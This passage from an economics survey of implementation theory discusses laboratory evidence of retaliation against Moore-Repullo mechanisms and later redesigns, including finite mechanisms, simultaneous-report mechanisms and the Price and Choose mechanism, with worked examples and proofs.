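A buyer who announces 240 for a good worth 260 gains 15 if he accepts the offer at 245 after a challenge. If he refuses, he gives up that 15 and the seller gets −250 instead of 495, so he pays about 2 cents for each dollar she loses. In an earlier draft, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), Fehr, Powell and Wilkening explain why a designer cannot do much about this. To separate a lie from the truth, the offer has to lie between the announced value and the next possible one. The gain from accepting after the smallest lie is therefore less than the gap between neighboring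 values, and the smaller that gap is, the less the buyer loses by refusing.

Small lies were common. After high effort, 54% of buyers' announcements were slightly below the truth. Sellers challenged only 26% of these, and 94% of the buyers they challenged refused the offer. Random mistakes cannot explain this refusal rate, because people who err at random still choose the better of two options at least half the time. Buyers who scored above the median for vengefulness in a questionnaire two weeks earlier were 28 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort.

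In this experiment, unlike the previous one, people judged each other correctly. After high effort, 82% of buyers thought it unlikely or impossible that the seller would challenge an announcement of 240. Most sellers thought that a buyer challenged over a small lie would probably or certainly refuse, so it was sensible for them to let the lie pass. Only 57% of sellers chose high effort. When the players could later opt out of the mechanism before each round, buyers did so 58% of the time. These results suggest a plausible answer to Maskin's question of why nobody offers such mechanisms commercially.

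### Attempts at repair

In one treatment, Fehr and colleagues then cut every price by 20, so that an honest buyer had more to lose. Small lies after high effort fell to 16%, but buyers now overstated the value in 38% of cases. They seem to have feared that sellers would resent the unequal split, 90 to 50, and challenge even a truthful report. Buyers still refused about 80% of justified challenges.

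Another treatment kept these lower prices and reduced the fine from 250 to 80. After high effort, sellers now challenged every small lie, and buyers refused the offers that followed 9 times out of 16. But 41% of buyers announced 100, the lowest value available, expecting a challenge and intending to accept. That gives a buyer 260 − 105 − 80 = 75 for certain. Honesty gives him 90 if the seller doesn't challenge him and −80 if she does, so lying is better if he thinks the chance of an honest announcement being challenged is above 9%. Buyers accepted nearly all the offers that followed these large lies, since refusing would have cost them 155, compared with 15 after a small lie.

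A third treatment kept the original terms and trained 80 students intensively. The instructions spelled out the other side's incentives, and each student practised for six rounds against a computer that played the equilibrium. High effort rose to 78%, small lies after high effort fell to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of them. Refusals depended on what they cost:

| Announcement for a good worth 260 | Cost of refusing the offer | Buyers who refused |
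|---|---|---|
| 240 | 15 | 15 of 20 |
| 220 | 35 | 5 of 10 |
| 200 | 55 | 3 of 12 |

The numbers are small, and different people chose different lies, but the pattern is consistent with people being willing to pay only a limited amount for revenge. The *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), also by Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, concludes that training did not reduce retaliation. That seems too strong, since refusals after these small lies fell from 94% to 55%. Some of the original refusals may have been due to confusion.

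Even so, the average pair earned 54.5, well below the 90 it could have earned without the mechanism. More sellers challenged, so the share of small lies after high effort that ended in two fines and a destroyed good rose from about 24% to 40%. Buyers opted out as often as before.

### A model of retaliation

In the model that Fehr and colleagues use, player *i* chooses her move to maximise

π<sub>*i*</sub> − ψ<sub>*i*</sub>λ<sub>*i*</sub>π<sub>*j*</sub>,

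where π<sub>*i*</sub> and π<sub>*j*</sub> are the two players' expected money payoffs. ψ<sub>*i*</sub> is the most she would ever pay to take a dollar from the other player. λ<sub>*i*</sub> runs from 0 to 1 and measures her grievance. It is 0 if she expects at least what the intended rule would give her, and it rises as the other player's plans leave her further below that.

A challenged buyer is fully aggrieved, even if he lied, because he now expects less than he would have received from honest dealing. After announcing 240, he refuses if ψ exceeds 15/745, or about 0.02. A seller who expects a refusal is also aggrieved, but if she lets the lie pass, she keeps 175 and the buyer gets 85. If she challenges, both end up with −250. She would give up 425 to take 335 from him, so she would challenge only if ψ exceeded 1.27, and people in experiments are rarely that vindictive. The thresholds differ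 because the buyer has already paid his fine when he decides whether to retaliate, while the seller can still avoid hers.

Fehr and colleagues prove that, for any fines and prices, a mechanism of this type fails for some distribution of ψ, even if buyers and sellers are equally vindictive on average. A buyer who will retaliate and a seller who won't are enough to make it fail.

Retaliation does not need fines, either. Brown and Velez (2016) found second movers who harmed first movers in procedures for dividing common property.

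### Giving the seller a grievance

The model suggests charging the seller's fine earlier. In the *retaliatory-seller mechanism*, both players announce the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If they disagree, the seller pays her fine at once and then decides whether to challenge. The buyer's fine and offer are as before, but the seller pays no further fine if the buyer refuses the offer.

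With the fine and prices of the main experiment, a seller who expects a refusal now gives up only 175 to take 335 from the buyer, because she loses her 250 in any case. A ψ of 0.52, down from 1.27, is enough to make her challenge. Revenge also costs the buyer slightly more, at 3 cents per dollar.

Fehr and colleagues tested the new mechanism with and without intensive training. These figures come from the first ten rounds of each treatment:

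| | Original | Original, trained | Retaliatory-seller | Retaliatory-seller, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who chose high effort | 57% | 78% | 70% | 92% |
| Small lies after high effort | 54% | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| Refusals after a justified challenge | about 80% | 51% | 26% | 25% |

With training, buyers told the truth in 94% of cases after high effort. Nearly every seller who faced an understatement challenged it, as the model predicts. The drop in refusals is harder to explain because refusing out of revenge still cost so little, though some of the remaining lies were large, which made refusing more expensive.

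Fehr and colleagues describe the rates of truth-telling and efficiency as high, but efficiency depended heavily on training. Without training, the two announcements disagreed in 46% of pairings. The share of pairings that combined high effort with matching announcements was only 42% without training, compared with about 84% with it.

In theory, too, the new mechanism is better only at partial implementation. With the same fines and offers, it has an honest equilibrium whenever the original does, and also for some pairs of vindictive players for whom the original has none. But it can add a dishonest equilibrium. If both players are vindictive enough, both may announce 240 for a good worth 260, because a seller who told the truth would start a dispute that leaves both of them worse off. For the same players, the original mechanism may have only honest equilibria.

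A designer could try to remove the means of retaliation by using rules with an *insurance property*, which Bierbrauer and Netzer had studied. Under such rules, an honest player's payoff does not depend on what the other player reports. Fehr and colleagues show that in a two-party sale where no money goes to outsiders, this property means the price can depend only on whether the parties trade. If the item always changes hands, the price must be constant, so it cannot be set at 14 or 10 according to quality.

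### Students, stakes and shorter mechanisms

All the participants in the Melbourne experiments were undergraduates at one university. In the first experiment, they earned about 51 Australian dollars on average for an hour and a half. Revenge would cost more in total if the stakes were larger, but if every price and fine rose in proportion, the buyer would still pay 2 cents to take a dollar from the seller. It is an open question how companies would respond to that ratio.

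The students also had no say in the rules and did not negotiate with their partners beforehand. Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that parties who design their own contract would discuss how the game might be played, and so would have less reason to fear an irrational partner. The researchers accepted the point and left it for later experiments. The gains from training in the other study suggest that discussion could help, although participants in that study received an explanation from an experimenter, not reassurance from their partner.

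Some sequential mechanisms do well in the laboratory. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) studied how two parties can choose an arbitrator, and argued for using as few stages as possible. In their shortlisting procedure, one party names some of the candidates and the other picks from that list. Subgame perfection predicted behaviour well. The procedure has no fines, and a second mover who wants to hurt the first must pick an arbitrator she herself likes less.

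## 2022 to 2023: mechanisms redesigned to withstand both departures

Two overlapping groups of economists tried to design mechanisms without these weaknesses. In *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) considered only monotonic rules and built a one-shot mechanism that withstands any small enough doubt about the state. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) built two-stage mechanisms for any rule, monotonic or not, and tested one of them in the laboratory.

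### The trouble with integers

Many mechanisms that followed Maskin's rule out unwanted outcomes with a contest in which players choose whole numbers and no equilibrium exists. Jackson objected in 1992 that this proves little about what people would do. Some mechanisms instead use a finite version, the *modulo game*, in which players choose from a short list of numbers and the sum determines the winner. But every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomize, so the unwanted outcomes may return in mixed strategies, which many proofs ignored.

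A designer who worries about small doubts must take mixed equilibria into account. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that the outcome of a mixed equilibrium can be the limit of pure equilibria in nearby games, where players are slightly unsure of each other's preferences, so a bad outcome can occur even if no player randomizes.

Without money, there is sometimes no way out. In an example of Jackson's, the planner wants *a* in state θ and *c* in state θ′:

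| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Player 1, both states | *a*, *b*, then *c* and *d* equally |
| Player 2, state θ | *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* |
| Player 2, state θ′ | *b*, *a*, then *c* and *d* equally |

This rule is monotonic. Any mechanism for it must give the players some way of reaching *a*, because the planner wants *a* in state θ. In state θ′, both players prefer *a* and *b* to *c*, but player 1 likes *a* best and player 2 likes *b* best. In a finite mechanism, each can keep changing strategy in response to the other to get the outcome they prefer, and this produces a mixed equilibrium that sometimes gives *a* or *b* instead of *c*.

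Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues prove that, with lotteries and transfers, a finite mechanism can implement a social choice function in Nash equilibrium, mixed equilibria included, if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The theorem assumes quasi-linear utility and finitely many states. It holds even with two players and does not need Maskin's no-veto condition. Reporting honestly is always an equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine in any equilibrium.

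### Two reports from each player

Each player submits a *personal report* of her own preferences and a *full report* of everybody's. The designer picks one player's full report at random as a proposal and checks another player's personal report for an objection. Suppose the proposal describes state θ̃, while player *j*'s personal report gives her preferences as θ<sub>*j*</sub>. She objects if the designer has an outcome *x* for which

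*u<sub>j</sub>*(*x*, θ̃<sub>*j*</sub>) ≤ *u<sub>j</sub>*(*f*(θ̃), θ̃<sub>*j*</sub>) and *u<sub>j</sub>*(*x*, θ<sub>*j*</sub>) > *u<sub>j</sub>*(*f*(θ̃), θ<sub>*j*</sub>).

She gains from *x* only if the proposal misdescribes her. Monotonicity guarantees that someone has such an outcome available whenever the proposal would lead to the wrong result.

The sale at 14 or 10 becomes monotonic if the buyer always has a 1% chance of not getting the item, and it can then illustrate Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues' mechanism, though the numbers are only illustrative. Only the buyer's preferences vary, so he states the quality in each of his two reports, and the seller states it once.

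| Proposal | Outcome without objection | Outcome after objection | Change for buyer, quality high | Change for buyer, quality low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 99% chance of the item for 10 | the item for certain, for 10.11 | 3.86 to 3.89 | −0.10 to −0.11 |
| "High" | 99% chance of the item for 14 | no item, pays 2 | −0.14 to −2 | −4.10 to −2 |

If the full reports agree and nobody objects, the designer carries out the proposal. Otherwise she carries out either the proposal or the objection, except for a 1-in-1,000 chance that both players lose 20 instead. In that case there is an even chance that she also acts on the buyer's personal report, and he buys at 12 if he wrote "high" and goes without if he wrote "low". He therefore strictly prefers to write the truth in his personal report whenever there is any chance that it will matter.

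If the two full reports disagree about the buyer, he also pays a fine of 20. The seller receives 20 if her version matches his personal report, and pays 20 if it doesn't. The buyer's personal report doesn't affect his own fines.

Suppose now that quality is high and all three entries say "low".

1. The buyer gains slightly by changing his personal report to "high", because he then has a chance of getting the item for certain at 10.11.
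2. The seller now does better to write "high". She contradicts the buyer's full report but matches his personal one, so she collects 20.
3. The buyer changes his full report to "high" to avoid the fine.

All three entries are now true, and the price is 14.

### Why randomizing does not help

The general proof must cover players who mix true and false reports. It starts from the fact that a player lies in her personal report only if the lie cannot affect the outcome. So whenever she lies, the full reports must agree, with no objection between her and any other player.

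If all the personal reports are certain to be true, the fines make everyone's full report true as well. If somebody sometimes lies in her personal report, the others must all name the state she names when she lies. She must also name that state the rest of the time, because she would pay a fine for describing herself differently. If she sometimes described the others differently, their personal reports would matter and would have to be true, and the fines would then make her describe them truthfully every time. So everybody always names the same state.

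Nobody objects to that state in equilibrium. An objection would make the personal reports matter, so they would all be true. The full reports would then be true too, and nobody can object to the true state. The state that the players name may still be false, but by monotonicity it leads to the same outcome as the true one.

With at least three players, a simpler mechanism is enough if the designer ignores mixed equilibria. Players report only the state. A lone dissenter can get an objection outcome, and the next player in a fixed order pays a double fine unless she joins the dissent. No pure-strategy equilibrium then involves disagreement, but the mechanism is close to a modulo game and has bad mixed equilibria. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues can drop players' reports about themselves from the full report, and still cover mixed equilibria, when every combination of individual preferences is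 a possible state.

### What finiteness gives, and what it leaves out

The full mechanism withstands every kind of small doubt about the state, including doubts about one's own preferences. It is finite, so it has an equilibrium at every nearby prior. It is also one-shot, so its equilibria have a closed graph and their outcomes approach the desired one as the doubts vanish. Chung and Ely, and later Aghion and colleagues, had obtained similar results for monotonic rules, but they used integer contests and considered only pure strategies. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues show that a mechanism people could actually use can meet the same robustness requirement.

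The theorem does not specify how small the doubts must be, but in the sale they must be tiny. Departing from honest play can lose a player as little as about 0.015, while the seller could gain about 24 by switching reports if the buyer's reports were not what she expected. So *p* must be above about 0.9997 for the common *p*-belief calculation to guarantee that honesty remains an equilibrium.

Near-best play does more damage. When quality is high and all three reports are "low", the buyer's payoff is 3.86. Objecting by changing his personal report would gain him less than 0.004, and it would set off further changes that end with him paying 14 and getting a payoff of −0.14. A buyer who ignores so small a gain, or who foresees those changes, leaves the report as it is. The seller can't break the agreement alone, because she would contradict both of the buyer's reports and pay 20. So the wrong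 price is an equilibrium outcome for players who ignore gains of 0.004 or less.

Larger fines don't help, because the buyer's personal report never affects his fines. The designer has to make objections more valuable, which in this sale means withholding the item more often. If she withholds it with probability *w*, the buyer's gain from a justified objection and his loss from an unjustified one cannot both exceed *w*. If players ignore losses of 0.10, she would have to withhold the item more than 10% of the time, although it is worth at least 10.

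If there are at least three players and the rule is monotonic even when objections can't involve money, the designer can make the fines as small as she likes. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues borrow this method from Abreu and Matsushima's work on exact implementation. Small fines are useful when people can't pay much, but players who ignore small losses would ignore them too.

### Report first, choose afterwards

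Chen, Holden and colleagues returned to sequential play but assumed less about how players reason. Subgame perfection requires players to keep believing that the others are rational, even after a move that no rational player would have made. *Initial rationalizability* requires this belief only at the start of the game. Each player's plan must be a best response, at every point she might reach, to some belief about the others' plans. Her initial belief may include only plans that survived earlier rounds of deletion, but after a move that this belief ruled out, she may believe anything.

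This weaker assumption allows more kinds of behaviour, which makes full implementation harder. But Chen, Holden and colleagues prove that their *simultaneous-report mechanisms* can fully implement any social choice function under it when players have full information.

An invented two-stage mechanism shows how this is possible for the original sale, in which the buyer always gets the item. The buyer and seller report the quality at the same time. If both report "high", they trade at 14, and if both report "low", they trade at 10. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 20 and then either buys at 12 or goes without. Buying confirms a report of "high", and going without confirms "low". The seller receives 20 if his choice confirms her report and pays 20 if it doesn't. She also receives the 12 if he buys.

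If the buyer makes the better choice after a disagreement, the payoffs are as follows, with his first:

| Buyer's report, seller's report | Quality high | Quality low |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| High, low | −18, −8 | −20, 20 |
| Low, high | −18, 32 | −20, −20 |
| Low, low | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |

A buyer who must choose after a disagreement buys at 12 only if quality is high. His choice depends only on his own valuation, not on what he now thinks of the seller. If the seller expects him to choose this way, she does better by reporting truthfully, whatever he reports. The buyer expects her to report truthfully and makes the same report.

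The fines resemble those in the one-shot mechanism, except that a choice replaces the personal report. The buyer makes that choice only after a disagreement, when he can no longer change his report. The designer therefore never has to withhold the item in equilibrium, and the rule need not be monotonic.

### An apparent conflict

Chen, Holden and colleagues also show that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. This seems to contradict the 2012 theorem that every finite sequential mechanism for a non-monotonic rule gains a bad equilibrium under some small doubt about the state. The theorem still applies when the solution concept is initial rationalizability, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium survives initial rationalizability. A finite mechanism that fully implements a rule under initial rationalizability therefore also fully implements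 it in subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The results are compatible if the doubts are private-value perturbations, in which players are unsure only of each other's preferences. If the buyer in the invented mechanism knows the quality and the seller has a signal of it, the buyer's choice after a disagreement stays the same. As long as the seller thinks her signal has less than a 21% chance of being wrong, she does best to report it, whatever the buyer reports. The buyer does best to tell the truth if he thinks her report is more than 55% likely to be true. The price is then right whenever her signal is right, and there is no other equilibrium.

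The new mechanism also works in some cases where agents are unsure of their own preferences. In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, honest play was no longer an equilibrium when the buyer's signal was much more accurate than the seller's, because the seller believed the buyer's announcement over her own signal. In the new mechanism, the seller has to report before she hears the buyer's announcement, so honesty remains an equilibrium with the same signals.

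It fails when conflicting signals almost always mean low quality. Suppose that both players always report "low". If the seller unexpectedly reports "high", a buyer who saw "high" may conclude that she saw "low" and reported "high" by mistake. He then believes that quality is low and doesn't buy the item, which costs her 20. She therefore keeps reporting "low", and the buyer pays 10 for every item. Honest play is not an equilibrium with these signals either, because a seller who saw "high" could report "low", convince the buyer that quality is low and collect 20 instead of 14.

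No finite design could avoid all such cases, so a designer with a non-monotonic rule still has to know something about the players' doubts. In a 2026 survey of the field, Novikov therefore still describes Maskin monotonicity as the central condition.

### How much carelessness the test allows

The buyer's choice after a disagreement remains the weak point for near-best play. When quality is high, he loses 2 by not buying at 12. No test for this item can have a margin above 2 in both states, because the two valuations are only 4 apart. Not buying also lowers the seller's payoff by 52, from 32 to −20, so the buyer loses as little by taking revenge as he did in Moore and Repullo's mechanism.

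The consequences are milder, however. In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, a vindictive buyer can lie first and rely on the seller to back down. Here the seller has already committed herself. If she reports "high", a buyer who reported "low" pays the fine and ends up with −18 at best, however much he hurts her. Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium when the buyer is willing to give up 2 for revenge. But it is no longer the only one. A seller who expects him to report "low" will do the same, because contradicting him would bring her −20 instead of 10. Adversarial selection thus leaves partial implementation intact and destroys full implementation. (Fehr and colleagues' retaliatory-seller mechanism also starts with simultaneous announcements, but lets the seller back down after a disagreement.)

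Careless reporting does less harm. The seller loses at least 6 by misreporting if the buyer will choose correctly after a disagreement, and the buyer loses at least 18 by misreporting if he expects her to tell the truth. His final choice is the only decision in which a mistake can cost as little as 2.

### The simultaneous-report mechanism in the laboratory

Chen, Holden and colleagues found that a simultaneous-report mechanism performed well at getting people to tell the truth, with either full or incomplete information. It also produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than various earlier mechanisms.

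They then tried it on a two-sided hold-up problem, where both parties can invest before they trade and each may fear that the other will take most of the gain. The mechanism could induce efficient investment, which Maskin and Tirole had argued rational parties could achieve by contract. Such contracts need rules that are usually not monotonic.

Participants were also willing to use the mechanism when they had a choice, whereas buyers in the Melbourne experiment with large fines often opted out of Moore and Repullo's mechanism.

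The experiments are consistent with the 2012 theorem, which does not imply that people will reach a bad equilibrium. In the invented mechanism, the bad equilibrium requires a buyer to take a report of "high" as evidence that the seller saw "low". But success in the laboratory with one kind of noise does not guarantee that a mechanism will work under other patterns of doubt, or when partners have much more to gain from lying.

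### Players who only learn from regret

Even initial rationalizability assumes that people reason about each other's reasoning. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) sought a mechanism that works without this assumption. In a *correlated equilibrium*, players may receive private, related recommendations about what to do, and nobody gains by ignoring her own. For monotonic rules, Banerjee and colleagues construct a finite mechanism with only one such equilibrium, which gives the desired outcome.

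This matters because of a result Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000. If people play the same game many times and tend to switch to moves that would have served them better in the past, the frequencies of their combinations of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. If that set has only one member, these players eventually produce the right outcome nearly all the time. This takes many repetitions, which the parties to a single contract don't have.

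### Doubts that are not small

All these mechanisms assume that players know the state, or nearly know it. Novikov lists finite, direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the field's main unsolved problems, along with a systematic theory of which rules designers can implement when people are not fully rational. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) solves part of the first problem for players with private values, independent types and quasi-linear utility. If payments can be as large as the designer likes, a mechanism that only asks players for their types, and whose only equilibrium is honest reporting, can bring her as close as she wants to her payoff in any equilibrium of any other mechanism.

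The method adds side payments that average zero when everyone is honest. Suppose two bidders are each equally likely to be a high or a low type. If their reports match, bidder 2 pays bidder 1 an amount *K*, and if they differ, bidder 1 pays bidder 2 the same amount. When bidder 2 is honest, he reports each type half the time, so the side payments average zero for bidder 1 whatever she reports. But if he reported "high" more often than that, she would always report "high" to match him, and he would then want to switch to "low". With a large enough *K*, both must report each type about half the time. The original payments then make honesty strictly best, since a bidder with private values cares only about how often the other makes each report.

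The designer must know how common each type is. If the designer assumes that 50% of bidders are high types but the true share is 60%, bidder 1 can expect to gain 0.2*K* by reporting "high" whatever her type. The large *K* that was meant to make her report truthfully then gives her an incentive to lie if she is a low type.

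## 2022 to 2025: Price and Choose and the adversarial second mover

In the sale at 14 or 10, no test can cost a vindictive buyer more than 2. A designer worried about revenge would like to raise that cost. In the mechanism from *Price and Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2025), the first mover can raise it himself.

The Price and Choose mechanism, first posted in 2022, has no fines, lotteries or reports. The first player puts a price on every option, and the prices must sum to zero. The second player picks an option and pays the first player its price. If the price is negative, the first player pays the second. The aim is narrower than Moore and Repullo's, since the judge wants an efficient option and accepts whatever payment comes with it.

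Suppose the Kramers also own a holiday cottage. Joanna can have it, Ted can have it, or they can share it. In this invented example (in thousands of dollars), Ted sets the prices:

| Option | Worth to Ted | Worth to Joanna | Total | Price | Ted gets | Joanna gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joanna has it | 0 | 130 | 130 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Ted has it | 60 | 0 | 60 | −70 | −10 | 70 |
| They share it | 30 | 80 | 110 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

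At these prices, Joanna gets 70, the average of her three values, whatever she picks. In equilibrium she takes the cottage, the efficient outcome, and pays Ted 60.

### Why the outcome is efficient

Let there be *k* options. Write *M* for the highest total value of any option and Avg<sub>2</sub> for the chooser's average value. Because the prices sum to zero, her payoffs *u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − *p*(*a*) also average Avg<sub>2</sub>, whatever the prices. The best of them is at least as high as the average:

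max<sub>*a*</sub> [*u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − *p*(*a*)] ≥ Avg<sub>2</sub>.

Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, use this inequality for a related mechanism. The inequality also gives a short proof here. The two payoffs add up to the total value of the chosen option, which is at most *M*, so the first mover gets at most *M* − Avg<sub>2</sub>.

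He can get as close to that as he likes. Let him start from the prices

*p*\*(*a*) = *u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − Avg<sub>2</sub>,

which leave the chooser indifferent among all the options. He then lowers the price of an efficient option by a small amount δ and raises each of the other prices by δ/(*k* − 1). The efficient option is now her only best choice, and he gets *M* − Avg<sub>2</sub> − δ.

If an equilibrium gave him less than *M* − Avg<sub>2</sub>, he could therefore do better with a small enough δ. So he gets exactly *M* − Avg<sub>2</sub> in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. That leaves the chooser with Avg<sub>2</sub>, and the chosen option must be efficient. Her best payoff then equals her average payoff, so all her payoffs are the same and the prices must be *p*\*.

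An equilibrium exists in which the first mover posts *p*\* and the chooser picks an efficient option. If several options are efficient, the chooser can pick any of them in equilibrium, so the mechanism fully implements the set of efficient options.

At *p*\*, Joanna is indifferent, so she takes the cottage only if she breaks the tie in Ted's favour. Echenique and Núñez derive this from equilibrium rather than assume it. If she broke the tie any other way, Ted would have no best move, because he would always want to reduce δ a little further.

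### Who gets the surplus

Moving first is an advantage. Ted gets 60 when he sets the prices, but only 30, his average value, when Joanna does. Echenique and Núñez suggest auctioning the first move, with the winner paying the bid to the other player. Both would bid 15, and Ted would end up with 45 and Joanna with 85, whoever won. Each gets their average value plus half of the remaining 30.

The zero-sum rule protects the chooser, since Ted could otherwise set very high prices for every option. A cap on each price also protects her. With a cap of 60 and no zero-sum rule, Joanna would get her highest value minus 60, which is again 70. The mechanism could instead let her decline all the priced options and take a fixed fallback for free. The outcome is efficient in each case, although with a fallback it is efficient only among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the fallback would.

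Funaki and colleagues also let the chooser reject the whole price list and take any option without paying. If Joanna set the prices, Ted could reject them and keep the cottage, which is worth 60 to him, so she would have to pay him 60 to let her have it. The outcome is still efficient, but the advantage passes to the second mover.

With more than two players, each player except the last sets prices for the next, and the last chooses the option. Each player after the first then pays the one before her. Echenique and Núñez prove that the option is again efficient and that everyone except the first mover gets her average value. They also show that equilibrium outcomes remain efficient when a dollar is not always worth the same to a player, as long as her utility from money does not depend on the option chosen. They do not establish full implementation for that case.

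They left open whether people would reach efficient agreements in practice. Funaki and colleagues report a first answer from an unpublished 2025 experiment with two players and two options. Efficiency was high both in the original mechanism and in the version with a right to reject.

### A chooser who settles for nearly the best

The tie at *p*\* makes the exact equilibrium look very fragile. Suppose that there are three options, A, B and C, worth 1, 0 and −1 to each player, and that the chooser ignores losses of up to ε = 0.3. The table compares the exact prices with prices that favour A slightly:

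| Option | Exact price | First mover gets | Chooser gets | Adjusted price | First mover gets | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.85 | −1.85 | −0.15 |

At the exact prices, an adversarial chooser picks C, and the first mover gets −2 instead of 2. She can do this without accepting a lower payoff, because C and A are equally good for her. At the adjusted prices, either alternative would give her 0.45 less than A, which is more than she is willing to ignore, so she picks A. The first mover gives up 0.3 and secures 1.7.

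In an *ε-robust equilibrium*, selection is adversarial at every price list, and the first mover comes within ε of the most he can get given that selection. Echenique and Núñez prove that the efficient option is the only outcome of such an equilibrium if ε is small enough.

The proof again puts a floor under each player's payoff. Let the first mover adjust *p*\* as before, with δ = ε. The chooser now prefers the efficient option to every other by

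ε + ε/(*k* − 1) = ε*k*/(*k* − 1),

which is more than ε. It is therefore her only ε-maximizer, and he gets *M* − Avg<sub>2</sub> − ε. He may himself be settling for up to ε less than his best, so in any equilibrium he gets at least

*M* − Avg<sub>2</sub> − 2ε.

Now suppose that the chooser picks some option *a*. Her payoff from it is at most ε below her payoff from each of the other *k* − 1 options. Averaging over all *k* options, including *a* itself, gives

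*u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − *p*(*a*) ≥ Avg<sub>2</sub> − ε(*k* − 1)/*k*.

(The working paper prints this fraction upside down, though its condition on ε has it the right way up.) Adding the two floors shows that the total value of the chosen option is at least

*M* − [2 + (*k* − 1)/*k*]ε.

If every inefficient option falls short of *M* by more than the amount subtracted here, the chosen option must be efficient. In the example that amount is 0.8, and the next best option falls short by 2.

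It remains to check that an equilibrium exists. An adversarial chooser leaves the first mover with at most the payoff he would get if she made her exact best choice, and that payoff is at most *M* − Avg<sub>2</sub>. The adjusted prices therefore bring him within ε of the highest payoff he can get.

Echenique and Núñez assume for simplicity that only one option is efficient, but expect the result to hold more generally. It does, because the first mover can lower the price of any efficient option he likes. By the same calculation, when ε is larger the players may end up with an inefficient option, but they always lose less than 3ε in total value. In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, by contrast, a buyer willing to give up 1 for revenge could destroy the honest equilibrium.

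The argument also applies to Funaki and colleagues' two-player version. The chooser's floor there is her highest value minus ε, and the total loss is at most 3ε.

The gap between the best option and the next best matters more when there are infinitely many options. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) applies the mechanism to insurers who must divide a catastrophic loss. They set prices on every possible division, with the prices averaging zero, and the last insurer picks a division. Under full information and exact play, the outcome maximizes their total utility, even if the insurers disagree about how likely the losses are. But an infinite menu usually includes divisions only slightly worse than the best, so with near-best play one could hope only for a nearly efficient division.

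### The payment moves more than the option

In the example, near-best play changes the payment but not the option chosen. An adversarial chooser picks A only if it is her sole ε-maximizer, because any other ε-maximizer would be much worse for the first mover. At the posted prices, her payoff from A must therefore exceed her payoffs from B and C by more than 0.3 each. Her three payoffs average zero, so she gets more than 0.2 from A.

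The first mover can therefore get any amount below 1.8, and an equilibrium requires only that he get at least 1.5. The chooser pays between 0.5 and 0.8 for an option that would cost her 1 under exact play. She pays less because she is willing to do harm, even though she never does any. A judge who wanted a particular payment would have to accept this error, which shrinks in proportion to ε.

The proof that no bad option arises doesn't use the assumption that the chooser is adversarial. The adjusted prices leave her with a single near-best option, so her attitude to the first mover makes no difference. The floor on her payoff holds for every near-best option. The only requirements are that the first mover knows how she will choose and that she doesn't randomize. If she were kind and always picked the ε-maximizer that he liked best, he could charge as much as 1.2 for A and she would still pick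 it, so her attitude changes the price but not the option.

The result depends on when we measure the chooser's loss. Suppose she plans to pick B if the first mover posts exactly 1, 0 and −1, and otherwise to pick whatever is worst for him. The average of his three payoffs, like the average of hers, is the same at all prices, and here his average is zero. His worst payoff is therefore never above zero. He gets zero by posting exactly 1, 0 and −1, so he cannot do better, and the players lose the total payoff of 2 that A would have given them.

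Her plan doesn't reduce her payoff as long as he posts the exact prices, so it counts as fully optimal if we judge it at the start of the game. But it contains an empty threat, because picking C after he posted the adjusted prices would reduce her payoff by 0.45. Echenique and Núñez exclude this threat by requiring her choice to give her within ε of her best payoff after every price list.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, study this requirement for games in general and contrast it with an older, looser standard of Radner's, which measures losses in advance. According to *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria, Second Version* (2003), every exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs meets the stricter requirement. If players do not randomize, any strategies that meet the requirement are also an exact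 subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs.

### Revenge in proportion to the harm

A fixed ε leaves out the damage that revenge does. Suppose instead that Joanna would pay up to ψ dollars to take a dollar from Ted. She then chooses the option that maximizes

*u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − *p*(*a*) − ψ[*u*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *p*(*a*)].

This is a simplified form of the model that Fehr and colleagues used, with her grievance held constant. Dividing by 1 + ψ turns the expression into *v*(*a*) − *p*(*a*), where

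*v*(*a*) = [*u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − ψ*u*<sub>1</sub>(*a*)] / (1 + ψ).

Ted therefore faces an ordinary chooser whose values are *v*, and the original proof applies. The outcome maximizes *u*<sub>1</sub> + *v*, which equals (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 + ψ), so it is the same option as before.

Joanna's spite changes only what Ted gets, which is now

(*M* − Avg<sub>2</sub> + ψAvg<sub>1</sub>) / (1 + ψ).

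If Joanna would pay 50 cents to take a dollar from Ted, he charges her 50 for the cottage instead of 60. However spiteful she is, he never gets less than 30, his average value, because he can set prices that leave him indifferent among the three options. If Ted is spiteful instead, nothing changes, because he already leaves Joanna with the least that the rules allow.

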